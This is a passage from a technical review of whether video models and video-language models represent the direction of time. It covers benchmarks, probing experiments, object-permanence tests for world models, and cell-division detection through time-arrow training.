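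In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) edited home videos and asked models what was odd about them. Some edits changed the picture, such as inserting an object, and others changed time, such as shuffling frames or cutting out several seconds. People detected 93% of the picture edits and 97% of the time edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91% and 31%. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much newer and larger model than the Qwen models above, detected 68% and 3%. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised detection of picture edits from 19% to 56% but left detection of time edits at about 3%.

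*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested open models with up to about eight billion parameters on questions about ordinary clips, then on the same questions about the reversed clips. Among models with about four billion parameters, no existing model answered both versions correctly more than 35.4% of the time. The paper's own model, trained on clips altered in speed, order and direction, did so 47.7% of the time. Sensitivity to time is therefore improving in some open models, but mainly in those trained for it.

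### Video questions that don't depend on order

Many video-language models scored well on tests of video understanding before anyone asked them about direction. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) explained these scores by rerunning common benchmarks with the frames reversed or shuffled. They kept the original answers, so a model that follows the order of events should do worse on the altered clips. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

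| Benchmark | Original order | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITATECS | 83.0% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| NExT-QA | 81.5% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| VideoMME, short clips | 72.3% | 71.0% | 69.6% |
| TempCompass | 73.9% | 57.2% | 65.2% |
| TVBench | 54.7% | 33.7% | 42.3% |
| Vinoground, choosing a caption | 61.1% | 38.7% | 49.5% |

Order hardly matters on the first three benchmarks, because a model can answer most of the questions from the objects and the setting. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can identify what happened first.

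In the last three rows, the model's answers did depend on the order of the frames. On Vinoground, the model chooses which of two captions fits a clip, so guessing gives 50%. With shuffled frames, it did no better than guessing. With reversed frames, it scored well below 50%, so it tended to pick the caption that described the events in the opposite order from the original clip.

Yet the same model did about as well as guessing when Xue's team asked about direction. The model receives one video containing a clip and its reversed copy, separated by two seconds of black, and has to say which part is reversed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.0% on shots from feature films and 51.6% on clips from UCF101. Most of the other open models had the same two scores because they gave the same answer whatever the video showed. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and 54.0%.

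A model can therefore use the order of events to choose a caption and still be unable to identify which of two clips runs backward. This is partly because choosing between "opens the door, then sits down" and the reverse requires only the order of events, while recognising reversed film also requires having learned which order is normal and then reporting the mismatch.

### Rewarding a different answer for reversed film

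Xue's team tried to correct this with a training method called ArrowRL. The model watches a clip and writes eight answers to a question or eight descriptions of what happens. It also writes one answer for the reversed clip. Each of the eight answers then earns

reward = similarity to the reference answer + α × (1 − similarity to the answer for the reversed clip)

Another language model rates similarity from 0 to 1. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. α is normally 0.5 but drops to zero when the answer for the reversed clip is already close to the reference, as it would be for a clip of cats eating.

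In one of the paper's examples, a woman puts cheese on a board. The model describes the reversed clip as a person picking up a piece of cheese. For the forward clip, the second term of the reward is 0.6 for "arranging various types of cheese", because that could fit either version, and 0.8 for "placing a piece of yellow cheese". The reward therefore discourages vague descriptions that fit both directions.

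The researchers trained three models with this method and tested them on AoTBench, which combines the direction question with caption matching and 1,800 order-sensitive questions from older benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 56.2% to 60.7%. Without the term for reversed clips, the score was 55.6%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 57.4%, so most of the gain came from that term. Some of the improvement on the 1,800 questions may come from how the researchers chose them. They removed questions that three models had all answered correctly, which lowered the starting scores of the two they later trained. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved on the full Vinoground test, where it matched both captions in a pair to the right clips in 42.4% of cases, up from 31.4%. Guessing would give 25%.

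Gains on the direction question were uneven. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 50.0% to 69.1% on the film shots and from 51.6% to 72.6% on UCF101, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only one to three points. The special reward could not have directly caused these gains, because the researchers didn't apply it to direction questions. On UCF101, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher without the reward (59.2%) than with it (54.8%).

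ArrowRL trains a model to describe a clip and its reversal differently. Placing cheese and picking it up are both ordinary events, so a model can earn the full reward for a clip of either one without representing anything as irreversible. The score for reversed actions that researchers used on V-JEPA didn't require a model to represent irreversibility either.

*ArrowGEV* (2026) extends the idea to finding when an event happens in a long video. It separates events that become something else when reversed from those that look the same either way. After training, the model's results on forward and reversed video differed more for the first group and less for the second. This is a better target than increasing the difference for all events, because a model that always changed its answer on reversed video would be wrong about the second group.

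### Describing the usual event instead of the film

Video-language models often describe a reversed clip as if it were playing forward. In an example from Sethuraman and colleagues, a model said a candle was melting when the reversed clip showed it growing back. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports the same error with 95 clips that were already reversed in TempCompass. Models answered that a building was "being constructed" in a reversed time-lapse that showed it coming down.

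These errors seem to conflict with the claim that the models lack assumptions about time. A model that calls a growing candle "melting" must have some expectation of what candles do. People have such expectations too, as their 39% error rate on reversed clips shows, but they set them aside when they see a splash run backward. In these examples, the models followed their expectations instead of what the clip showed.

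A model could expect a candle to melt without using any physics, because captions that mention candles often mention melting and the model could learn the link from text alone. An experimenter could check this by showing the model a single frame and asking what is happening. If the model gives the same answer for the whole reversed clip, the movement did not affect its answer.

### Where the signal is lost

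Han and colleagues tried to find which part of the model causes the errors. They used the same 424 videos as *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, which four of the five authors had also worked on.

They began with the encoder. Their probes on frozen V-JEPA features were right up to 88.8% of the time, close to people's 89.2%. Probes on the encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which process a video largely frame by frame, were right 49.5% and 50.7% of the time. This suggests that the Qwen models fail because their encoders lose the direction of the clip.

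That conclusion is too strong because, as the DINOv2 result showed, this probe largely ignores the order of the features, and a frame-by-frame encoder's information about direction is in that order. Kim, Kim and Choi used a probe that takes the position of each feature into account. It judged direction correctly 65.3% of the time with SigLIP, a strictly frame-by-frame encoder, and 80.8% with V-JEPA. Sethuraman and colleagues could also read direction from the Qwen2.5-VL encoder with a linear probe, though they measured almost no exchange of information between its frames. The direction signal weakened in the language model, and accuracy was at chance in the late layers.

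A frame-by-frame encoder therefore represents each frame separately, along with its time, and leaves the language model to compare frames and work out what moved. V-JEPA's encoder already does much of this comparison. Fine-tuning the two Qwen models on Han's much larger training set still left them at chance, so the comparison is hard to learn from direction labels. But it isn't impossible, since ArrowRL brought Qwen2-VL-7B to around 70% on a somewhat easier version of the question that shows both directions.

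InternVideo2 was a cleaner test case for Han's team because its encoder compares frames. Training it to match clips with text cut the probe's accuracy at the last layer from 81.1% to chance but left the signal in the middle layers. In both versions of the encoder, accuracy was near chance in the first layer, began to rise at about the fifth and approached the human level by the fifteenth. A larger text-trained version with six billion parameters kept the signal into later layers but also lost it by the last layer.

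The complete model built on the text-trained encoder answered at chance, and fine-tuning it on direction didn't help. Han's team suspected that the problem was its connector, a Q-Former. A Q-Former has a fixed set of learned queries, each of which collects information from features across the whole picture and all time steps. The language model receives only what the queries collect. The team compared the Q-Former with a simple network that averages neighbouring features and converts the result into input for the language model. One version averaged only across the picture and kept all 16 time steps separate, while another averaged across time steps. They fine-tuned a language model with each connector and measured how often it named the right direction.

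| Connector | Encoder trained on video alone: 256 and 1,024 features passed on | Encoder also trained on text: 256 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | near chance | near chance |
| Simple network, time steps merged | 78.8%, 91.8% | 63.9%, 70.3% |
| Simple network, time steps kept | 92.0%, 95.1% | 68.2%, 73.1% |

Keeping the time steps apart helped most when the connector passed on few features. With 256 features, this raised the score by 13 points. The choice of connector mattered far more, since the Q-Former connector failed with both encoders.

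Han and colleagues say that the Q-Former disrupts temporal information, but its design alone can't explain the loss. Their probe, which works much like a Q-Former with a single query, read direction from the same features with 81% accuracy. A Q-Former could therefore pass on information about direction, but in these experiments it did not learn to, perhaps because the training signal, which reaches it only through the language model, is too indirect.

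Surprisingly, a language model using the text-trained encoder reached 73.1% (right-hand column), even though the probe had performed at chance on that encoder's last layer. Training on text had made the direction harder to extract but hadn't removed it. When a probe or model performs at chance, the information may therefore still be present.

### Present in the features, missing from the answer

Even with a good encoder and a good connector, a video-language model can fail to tell which way a clip runs. Han's team combined the InternVideo2 encoder trained on video alone with the connector that keeps time steps, and trained the system on about a million general instruction examples with images and videos. With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, it answered 50.7% of the benchmark correctly. When the researchers added questions about direction to the training, it reached 98.1%. With Mistral-7B,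 the scores were 48.6% and 94.8%. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so its features contained the direction of the clips in both cases, but the language model's answers reflected it only after the extra training.

Kim, Kim and Choi traced a similar signal, playback speed, through every stage of a model. In each of their 540 questions, the model saw two copies of one clip together and had to say whether one ran faster than the other, slower, or at the same speed, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A linear probe was right 86.7% of the time on the frozen V-JEPA features and 83.5% after the connector. Probes at the point in the language model where the answer forms were right between 47% and 54% of the time, and the model's own answers were right 33.7% of the time. After the researchers added training examples in which only the speed, order or direction of a clip determined the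 answer, the model answered 92.8% of the questions correctly.

Their explanation is that captions and ordinary questions rarely depend on speed. A caption such as "a man opens a door" is right at any speed, so a language model can do well in training while ignoring speed. The same applies to direction, because nearly every training clip runs forward and its caption doesn't mention the direction.

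*Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) found the same pattern with simple movement to the left, right, up or down. The models often answered wrongly, although a linear probe recovered the direction with 99.8% accuracy from the encoder and 96.5% after the connector. The connector did not cause these errors, so the loss in Han's experiments seems specific to certain connectors. Errors in the step from features to answer are more widespread.

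A model that fails to report direction may therefore still encode it. The 2025 results show only that the complete models, given those instructions, could not reliably say which way a film was running. V-JEPA and InternVideo2 learned to represent direction from video without direction labels, and ordinary language models learned to report it, so models built from such parts were missing the training that would make their answers depend on direction. Matta's team instead attributed the failure to missing assumptions about physics and causation.

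Only the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can probe those models' features, so nobody outside knows whether the models encode direction without using it in their answers or never encode it. Matta and colleagues suggest weak encoding as one possible reason why fine-tuning the open models failed.

### What a score of 98.1% shows

The rebuilt model beat people by nine points on a test that people find easy, partly because people answered quickly, without practice, and tended to assume that film runs forward. The model was trained on hundreds of thousands of clips, half of them reversed, so its training data gave it no reason to favor either direction.

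Overlap between training and test clips could also have helped. The final model trained partly on 170,000 clips from Moments in Time, where Hanyu's team got its test clips, and the paper doesn't say whether the training set excluded them. The collection has about a million videos, so roughly one test clip in six could have been in the training data. Overlap can't account for most of the score, because with Mistral-7B, training on direction in Something-Something v2 alone gave 95.1%, slightly more than the 94.8% from training on both collections.

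The model must still have been right about many clips that people got wrong. It might have detected small movements that people miss, or used shortcuts in the files, such as those Wei and colleagues found. The model's score on the 148 clips that Matta's team left out would help show which. People judged 61.1% of those clips correctly, because back-and-forth movement looks much the same in reverse. If the model scored 95% on them too, the next step would be to compress the clips again in reverse order and repeat the test. A model that relies on how balls fall and water splashes should keep its score on the new files.

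Whatever cues it uses, the model has not gained a general grasp of events in time. TVBench includes questions about which way an object moves, each with four possible answers. Direction training raised the 98.1% model's score on these questions from 21.6% to 28.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on telling opposite actions apart fell from 55.6% to 53.8%. The model could hardly recognise reversed film so reliably without registering movement, so it seems to have learned to use movement for that question and not for others.

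Han and colleagues take a more favourable view, because direction training raised average scores by up to 1.3 points on TVBench and up to 6.0 points on the direction questions of VITATECS. The TVBench gain is so small that confirming it would require repeated training runs. Xue's results show that VITATECS as a whole hardly depends on frame order, though its direction questions may depend on it more.

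In a more controlled comparison, Kim, Kim and Choi trained two versions of the same V-JEPA-based model. They trained the first on captions and ordinary questions only, and for the second they replaced a small share of that data with questions about the arrow of time. The second model judged direction correctly in 95.9% of unseen clips. It averaged 61.2% over 12 scores on other benchmarks, compared with 61.5% for the first. At an earlier stage of training, the model with direction training answered a question correctly for both a clip and its reversal 30.8% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the model without it.

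At least in this model, calling a reversed clip "backward" and correctly describing what happens in it are therefore separate skills. A system that understood reversed film as a viewer does would use the same observation for both. It would call the candle clip backward because the candle was growing, and would say so when asked what the candle was doing.

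## Permanence: objects that stay and changes that last

Training a network to judge the direction of time provides little signal for learning object permanence, because a ball that ceases to exist behind a screen is as impossible in a reversed film as in a forward one. It does provide a signal for detecting that a cup has broken, because cups break but don't mend themselves.

Suppose a film of a ball passing behind a screen has a probability of one in a million in either direction, and a film of a ball vanishing there has a probability of one in a trillion in either direction. The log-likelihood ratio ℓ from the first section is zero for both, so the best possible direction classifier gives each film a 50% chance of running forward. Their surprise, −ln p, differs. It is 13.8 for the first film and 27.6 for the second.

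Direction training also teaches a model less about lasting change than the cup example suggests. The model can learn that a film of shards becoming a cup is running backward, but a door can either open or close. If a video generator shows a closed door, turns the camera away and comes back to an open one, the order of those two states looks normal.

There are exceptions for object permanence too. If a whole cup rolls behind a screen and pieces slide out, a classifier can use this clue only by connecting the cup with the pieces, so training puts some pressure on it to represent what happens out of sight. A dissolving sugar lump has the opposite effect. Lumps disappear into tea and never emerge from it, so a network could learn that disappearing is a sign that the film is running forward. It might then rate the vanishing ball as "forward".

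### Surprise at a vanished ball

Researchers usually test object permanence in models by measuring surprise, a method they took from studies of how long infants look at impossible scenes. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues used pairs of films that match except for one event, such as whether a ball reappears from behind a screen. V-JEPA, which was not trained for this task, receives some frames and predicts the features of the next ones. Surprise is the distance between the predicted and actual features, and the film with more surprise counts as the model's answer for which one is impossible.

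V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and in 66% and 62% of the pairs in two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel. On object permanence, a smaller version scored 85.7% on IntPhys, 70.7% on GRASP and 72.1% on InfLevel, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%. The smaller version showed no reliable gain over untrained networks on collisions, or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

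VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks, and so did two video-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. VideoMAEv2 also learned from different videos, so its training method alone may not explain its result. The language models give no prediction error, so the researchers asked them which video was impossible. The models could answer wrongly even if their features contained the right answer. All these scores are best cases, because the researchers used the number of past frames that worked best for each model on each type of violation.

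The result fits the argument about direction, because V-JEPA's usual training task favours neither direction of time. To fill in a hidden area that a ball has entered, the network has to represent the ball while it is out of view. Scores were also above chance with other ways of masking the video, and with only 128 hours of training video. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* that V-JEPA models responded more strongly to reversed actions than rival models did, but this doesn't mean that one ability produced the other.

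### Longer gaps and moving cameras

The success did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 films that are more realistic and keep objects hidden for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away. Each scene has four films. In one example, a ball either rolls straight on or changes course, and its path is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, so a model can't succeed by favouring one kind of motion.

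The table shows accuracy on the original IntPhys, on the films whose answers the researchers kept secret, and on object permanence in the main set.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, secret answers | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 48.8% | 51.9% | 41.2% |
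| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.5% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% | 64.4% | 58.8% |
| People | not given | 92.4% | 100% | 99.3% |

V-JEPA 2's 56.4% is 97 of 172 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. The model also had an easier task than people did, because it compared two films while they judged one at a time. Its permanence scores are somewhat higher, but they come from small groups of films, with the best settings chosen separately for each group.

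V-JEPA 2 predicts features and Cosmos predicts compressed pixels, yet Cosmos came within two points of V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys. A model can therefore pass this simpler test without predicting features.

Bordes and colleagues suggest that the models' short memory explains much of the drop. The films last about ten seconds, and some models process only 16 frames at a time, so these models have to skip frames to cover both an object's disappearance and its return. The predictive models were also close to chance with a fixed camera, so camera movement can't be the main problem.

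### A camera that leaves and returns

When the camera turns back to a scene, a video generator has to draw it again, including anything that changed while it was out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one test, a cat on the floor starts to jump onto a bed, and the camera turns away and comes back. The cat should now be on the bed, but in the generated video it may still be on the floor, have vanished or have become two cats.

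The test has 25 kinds of scene, with four versions of the event in each. The versions differ in whether the object moves and whether its state changes. Folding a cloth where it lies, for example, changes its state but not its position. The prompt describes the event but not how the scene should look at the end.

A video can fail for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the camera never turning away or the picture becoming badly distorted. The researchers score these problems separately, and a video-language model checks whether the object left the view and came back clearly enough to judge. Only 2,073 videos passed. A second video-language model then answers yes-or-no questions about the object's position and state. The score is the average probability it gives to the answers that fit the event, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean 64% of the videos were right. The researchers compared the automatic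 scores with 2,547 human judgments.

| Model | Object left and returned | State while visible | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| ReCamMaster | 58.5% | 0.535 | 0.616 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1-14B | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |
| Kling v2.6 | 3.3% | 0.674 | 0.617 |

The models with the best visible scores, such as Hailuo, usually kept the object on screen, so they were rarely tested on its return. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, was tested on this most often and did no better than the others. Size didn't help within the Wan-Fun 2.1 family, where the 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 0.657 and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.621.

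Lu and colleagues conclude that when the camera returns to an object, models resume from the state it had when the camera left. The table alone can't establish this, because three of the six models scored higher on return than while the object was visible. These two scores come from different sets of videos, and some models may not have shown the event properly in the first place.

The four versions of each event provide better evidence. Adding a change of state in place lowered the state score on return by 0.068. It lowered the visible state score by only 0.031, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Adding a movement raised the score on return by 0.038. Gen3C scored 0.711 for events that moved the object and 0.559 for changes in place. Its record of where surfaces used to be can't contain a change that was never in view.

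Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, ran the missing comparison by generating the same processes with and without an interruption. Their 225 tasks include a burning match, a deflating mattress and water pouring into a glass. Partway through, a piece of cardboard blocks the view, the lights go out or the camera turns away. With an uninterrupted view, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro continued the process in 84.6% of the videos. With the interruption, this fell to 17.4%. (The separate results for the two models average about 15%, but the drop is enormous either way.)

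In most failures, the process stopped, so the match was no shorter after the cardboard was removed than before. Direction training would do little to correct this, because a match that pauses and then continues burning never runs backward. It could help only with the rarer errors in which the change reverses.

Models with camera controls mostly kept the whole scene still. HY-WorldPlay kept its scenes coherent in 88% of the videos but continued the process in none. A model could therefore do well at preserving objects in this test by keeping them unchanged. *MemoBench* (2026) reports a related problem in models without camera control, which raise their consistency scores by producing nearly static video. No model in its test scored above 0.6 for making objects reappear.

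All three tests rely on video-language models as judges. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a judge can tell whether a reappearance looks natural but not where the object went while hidden. Human agreement doesn't remove this problem, since people watching the same video can't see behind the cardboard either. A simulator avoids it by recording the true state of everything in the room.

### When someone undoes the change

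*Old Is Not False* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated rooms to study changes that don't last. An agent looks at an empty side table from the doorway, puts a pillow on it and looks again from the doorway. It then removes the pillow while standing across the room and returns to the doorway. The table is now empty, but the model's most recent stored view from the doorway shows a pillow.

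They tested FAR, a world model that draws each new frame from a memory of earlier frames labelled with their times. In 352 cases of this kind, it drew the current state 36% of the time and the outdated one 27% of the time. Most of the other frames were too poor or ambiguous to count as either. Reversing the time labels without changing the stored pictures raised the share of correct frames to 54% in these cases, but cut it from 43% to 3% in cases where an object had reached a new state. FAR was evidently drawing objects as they appeared in the latest view.

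This rule works for a broken cup, which stays broken, but it fails for doors, lights and pillows, which people constantly put back as they were. In a large collection of kitchen videos, people closed more than half of the cupboards, drawers and fridges they opened, usually within half a minute. Deleting outdated views doesn't solve the problem, because when the pillow arrives, the memory discards the picture of the empty table, which will be needed later. Methods that deleted contradicted frames this way scored between 2% and 14%.

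Wang and colleagues instead keep every frame and change its date. Their method, ReDate, reads a log of the agent's actions. When an action restores an earlier state, ReDate moves the date of the old picture of that state to just after the action, and dates the parts of other frames that are now wrong before everything else in view. This raised FAR's accuracy from 36% to 62% without any training. Of the 134 remaining errors, 120 occurred where the memory held no picture of the current state from the right position.

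The log and the rules for reading it determine which changes cancel out, so the generator didn't have to learn this. The method also assumes that only the agent changes the room. If somebody else removes the pillow, the log won't show it.

### Rewarding a return to the start

Some researchers use reversal to train world models as well as to test them. In *WorldCycle*, Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's errors are hard to measure after a long series of actions, because nobody knows exactly what the generated world should look like. But if the camera moves forward, turns left, turns right and moves back, the last frame should match the first.

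For m actions followed by their inverses in the opposite order, the frame after step i should match the frame after step 2m − i. The main reward is

average over i from 0 to m of exp(−α × d(frame i, frame 2m − i))

Here d is how far matching points have shifted between the two frames, relative to picture size, and α sets how sharply the reward falls as d grows. A second reward repeats the cycle up to eight times and compares each repetition with the first.

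A model could earn both rewards in full by ignoring the actions and repeating its first frame. The researchers therefore add rewards for following the actions and for picture quality.

They trained WorldPlay, an eight-billion-parameter model, and measured how much the last frame differed from the first. On the shortest videos, this error fell from 0.076 to 0.026. WorldCompass, an earlier method that trains the same model without cycles, had already reached 0.038. For combined actions, such as turning while moving forward, the score for following instructions rose from 0.136 to 0.553.

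The results on the longest videos (381 frames) are harder to interpret. The final error fell from 0.302 to 0.163, but the score for following actions was only 0.095, compared with 0.833 on the shortest videos. A camera that hardly makes the requested moves can finish near its starting point even if the model hasn't kept track of anything.

The training rewards a form of permanence, since a room has to be the same when the camera returns to it. However, it cannot reward a lasting change. Suppose the action is tipping a jug of water over a glass, and setting the jug upright is treated as its inverse. In a correct video, the water stays in the glass after the jug is upright again. The reward would favour a video in which the water flows back into the jug or never leaves it.

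Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be applied directly to irreversible processes or persistent changes of state. It could be limited to actions that can be undone, perhaps chosen with the kind of estimate that Grinsztajn's team trained for agents. But even for camera movements, the method works only if the scene is still. If a candle burns down while the camera moves forward and back, the reward penalizes the model for showing a shorter candle.

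### Predicting the past from the present

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-World*, apply reversal to ordinary video generation, where there are no actions to invert. Their generator produces a video in chunks. A second network, the reverse model, receives each new chunk and predicts the one before it. Training adds a penalty to the generator's usual objective:

penalty = |previous chunk − reverse model's prediction of it|²

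The reverse model also helps correct chunks during generation. It calculates the same difference before a chunk is finished, and the system adjusts the chunk to reduce that difference.

This penalty directly discourages violations of object permanence. If a dog vanishes between chunks, the reverse model can't recover it from the empty street. If a dog appears from nowhere, the reverse model wrongly predicts that it was there before. The penalty rises in both cases, whereas a direction label would give no information about either.

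The measured gains are moderate. An automatic judge rated 69.4% of five-second videos physically sound, up from 61.9% for the starting model, a difference of about ten videos. For clips from minute-long videos, the share rose from 59.5% to 70.9%, but the score from a second, Gemini-based judge fell from 75.7 to 75.4. Neither judge scores permanence separately.

Su and colleagues justify the method by claiming that any sequence obeying real-world dynamics must be reversible. In work on the arrow of time, a film is reversible if its events could plausibly happen in the opposite order, but the penalty requires only that the present contain enough information to work out the past. A smashing glass meets this requirement for a while, since the flying shards show where the glass was a moment ago, even though shards never reassemble.

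Pouring out water is therefore less of a problem for Cycle-World than for WorldCycle. While the water is flowing, the reverse model can learn that the jug was a little fuller just before. The difficulty comes when a process erases the evidence of what came before, as when someone wipes a whiteboard or a ball rolls to a stop. Suppose balls arrive from the left and the right equally often and stop in the middle. If a chunk shows only a ball at rest, the prediction with the lowest average penalty is a blend of both pasts, which is wrong every time. The generator could reduce its penalty by keeping the ball moving slightly.

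The researchers accept that their method fails when many pasts lead to the same present, but their examples are text and financial markets. They describe mechanical systems as inherently reversible. This is true when the description includes every particle, but a video doesn't show the microscopic motion that carries away a ball's energy.

Their mathematical bound on how far a generated video can drift from the real one also needs the opposite condition, that similar pasts lead to similar presents. It assumes that two different chunks always have different predecessors. But a cup wobbling on the edge of a table may fall or settle, so a single past can have two futures. A generator that picks the wrong future drifts from the real video without increasing the penalty.

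A still picture would pass this check as easily as it would pass WorldCycle's, because its past is easy to predict. The generator's main objective discourages still output by rewarding realistic video. Running both trained models on Ma's match and mattress examples would show whether the extra training had made them more likely to generate video in which a process stops when it should continue.

For processes with no inverse, Gu's team suggest checks based on conservation laws. The water the jug loses should equal the water the glass gains. But the amounts would also match if the water flowed back by itself, so the check would need another rule that the glass stays full until someone drinks from it or tips it out.

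## Probing for consequential change

A change is consequential if it alters which later states can be reached, or how hard they are to reach. A probe on an agent's features could give it a useful warning before it makes such a change, if those features distinguish consequential changes from others. But consequential changes often come with a visible arrow of time or a lot of movement, and the probe might detect only those cues.

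### Three properties that can come apart

A ceiling fan that always turns clockwise has a clear arrow of time, because a reversed film shows it turning counterclockwise. But its motion produces no consequential change, because each turn brings the blades back to where they started, as in the three-state ring from the first section.

A drying puddle is irreversible, since the vapour won't gather again on the same paving stone, but it rarely matters to anyone. When the side-effect penalty from Krakovna's team is based on comparing the agent's action with doing nothing, it doesn't apply to a puddle that would have dried anyway. But if the agent dried the puddle with a heater, it would incur a penalty for making states with that puddle unreachable, unless somebody had given those states a low weight. Whether a change matters therefore depends on what people or agents might want to do later, which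 a film of the puddle doesn't show.

By contrast, deleting the only copy of a file removes just one line from a list on the screen, but may destroy months of work. Dragging the file to the recycle bin removes the same line, but a click brings it back. A consequential change may even be invisible. In most tests of side effects, an unnecessary read counts as a wasted step at worst, but in Zhang's test worlds, reading a record can permanently remove an option that the agent needs.

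Some consequential changes are also easy to reverse. Locking a shop keeps customers out until somebody unlocks it.

The h-potential and the precedence classifier trained for agents respond to temporal order, so they could flag the puddle as readily as the file. Direction training can find important events only where those events also have the strongest arrow of time. This is nearly true of cells under a microscope.

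### Finding cell divisions without labels

When a cell divides, the two halves don't merge again, while the empty background looks the same whether the film plays forward or backward. Gallusser and colleagues used this difference to train a network on unlabelled microscope films. They cut two small patches from the same place in successive frames, swapped them half the time, and had the network identify the original order.

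The network has two parts. The first, with about two million adjustable weights, processes each patch separately and represents every pixel with 32 numbers. The second compares the two representations and has only about 5,000 weights. Because the second part is so small, the first has to represent each cell's condition well enough for a simple comparison to show which patch came earlier.

The researchers built the second part so that swapping the patches always swaps its answer. With an ordinary design, training made little progress at first. They added a small penalty for redundancy among the 32 numbers. When the microscope took pictures often, they left longer gaps between frames to match the pace of the cells.

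The network had two likely shortcuts, because cells can drift steadily across the picture and the fluorescent dye fades under the microscope's light, darkening later frames. To hide these cues, the researchers randomly shifted, rotated and stretched the patches and changed their brightness. In films of human cancer cells, this lowered accuracy on non-dividing cells from about 80% to 68%, which suggests the network had been using such cues. The remaining accuracy could come from real changes such as growth. Accuracy was about 50% on empty background and almost 100% on dividing cells.

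To see what the network relied on in a full frame, the researchers made attribution maps, which score each part of a picture by how much its features contributed to the answer. The maps were dark except for a few small spots. In the frames they examined from fly wings, dog kidney cells and yeast, nearly all of the six highest-scoring spots contained a dividing cell, although the network was given no labels for cell division.

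This works because, if the parts of a frame change independently, the log-likelihood ratio ℓ of the whole frame is the sum of the values for its parts. Background adds nothing and a resting cell adds little, so most of the total comes from the few cells that are dividing.

### What a few labels add

The researchers next tested whether the features reduced the need for human labels. To detect dividing cells in fly wings, they trained a linear classifier with only 100 weights on the frozen features, using 76 labelled crops. Its average precision was 0.90, where 1 means that it ranked every crop with a division above every crop without one. A larger network trained from scratch on the same 76 crops reached 0.77. With 2,328 labelled crops, the advantage nearly disappeared, as a small network on the frozen features scored 0.96 and the one trained from scratch scored 0.95.

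The features also helped with harder tasks. Given 117 labelled kidney cells, a classifier that used them identified the stage of division with 90% accuracy, compared with 83% for one trained from scratch. In outlining cells that had just divided, a model that used the features scored almost as well with 3% of the labels (0.67) as a model trained from scratch on all of them (0.68).

Yeast was the exception. The frozen features did slightly worse than training from scratch at finding newly formed buds, perhaps because the cells were packed more densely in some films than in others. Direction training had still given the network a useful start, since fine-tuning the features on 120 labelled frames scored 0.64, against 0.39 for training from scratch.

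### Moving cells and debris as false alarms

Chen, Namboodiri and Sero tested the method on another film in *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Cell Event Recognition through Time Arrow Prediction*. Their classifiers had to flag crops that showed a cell dividing or dying, which made up 13% of the test crops. In the table, precision is the share of flagged crops that contained an event, and recall is the share of events that the classifier flagged.

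| Source of the features | Linear classifier: precision, recall | Small network: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direction training, then frozen | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.89 |
| Trained on the event labels | 0.60, 0.82 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Random, never trained | 0.34, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.80 |

Direction training gave the best result with the small network. With the linear classifier, half of the alarms were false. Chen's team found that these false alarms could come from cells moving across the picture, dead cells changing in contrast, and passing debris. They suggest that the features may respond to anything that indicates the direction of time, even if it is unrelated to a cell's state.

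Random features did surprisingly well, and the design of the test may explain part of this. The team took about 95,000 random crops from 95 pairs of frames and shuffled them before splitting them into training and test sets. Each pair supplied about 1,000 crops of 48 × 48 pixels, which together have more than twice the area of a 1,024 × 1,024 frame, so many test crops must overlap training crops. This overlap probably raised all the scores. Direction training also used every frame of the film, though without event labels.

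Accuracy at judging direction rose with the width of the crop, from 82% at half the training width to 97% at the training width and 100% at double that width. A wider crop is more likely to contain a division or some other cue. Once accuracy reaches 100%, it no longer shows which cue the network used, and the same was true of the perfect accuracy on the cold spin chain.

In these films, the changes that show which way time runs are mostly the same ones that are irreversible and important. In a film of an office, the same method would probably highlight steam rising from a cup and miss a deleted file.

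### What V-JEPA 2 represents about motion

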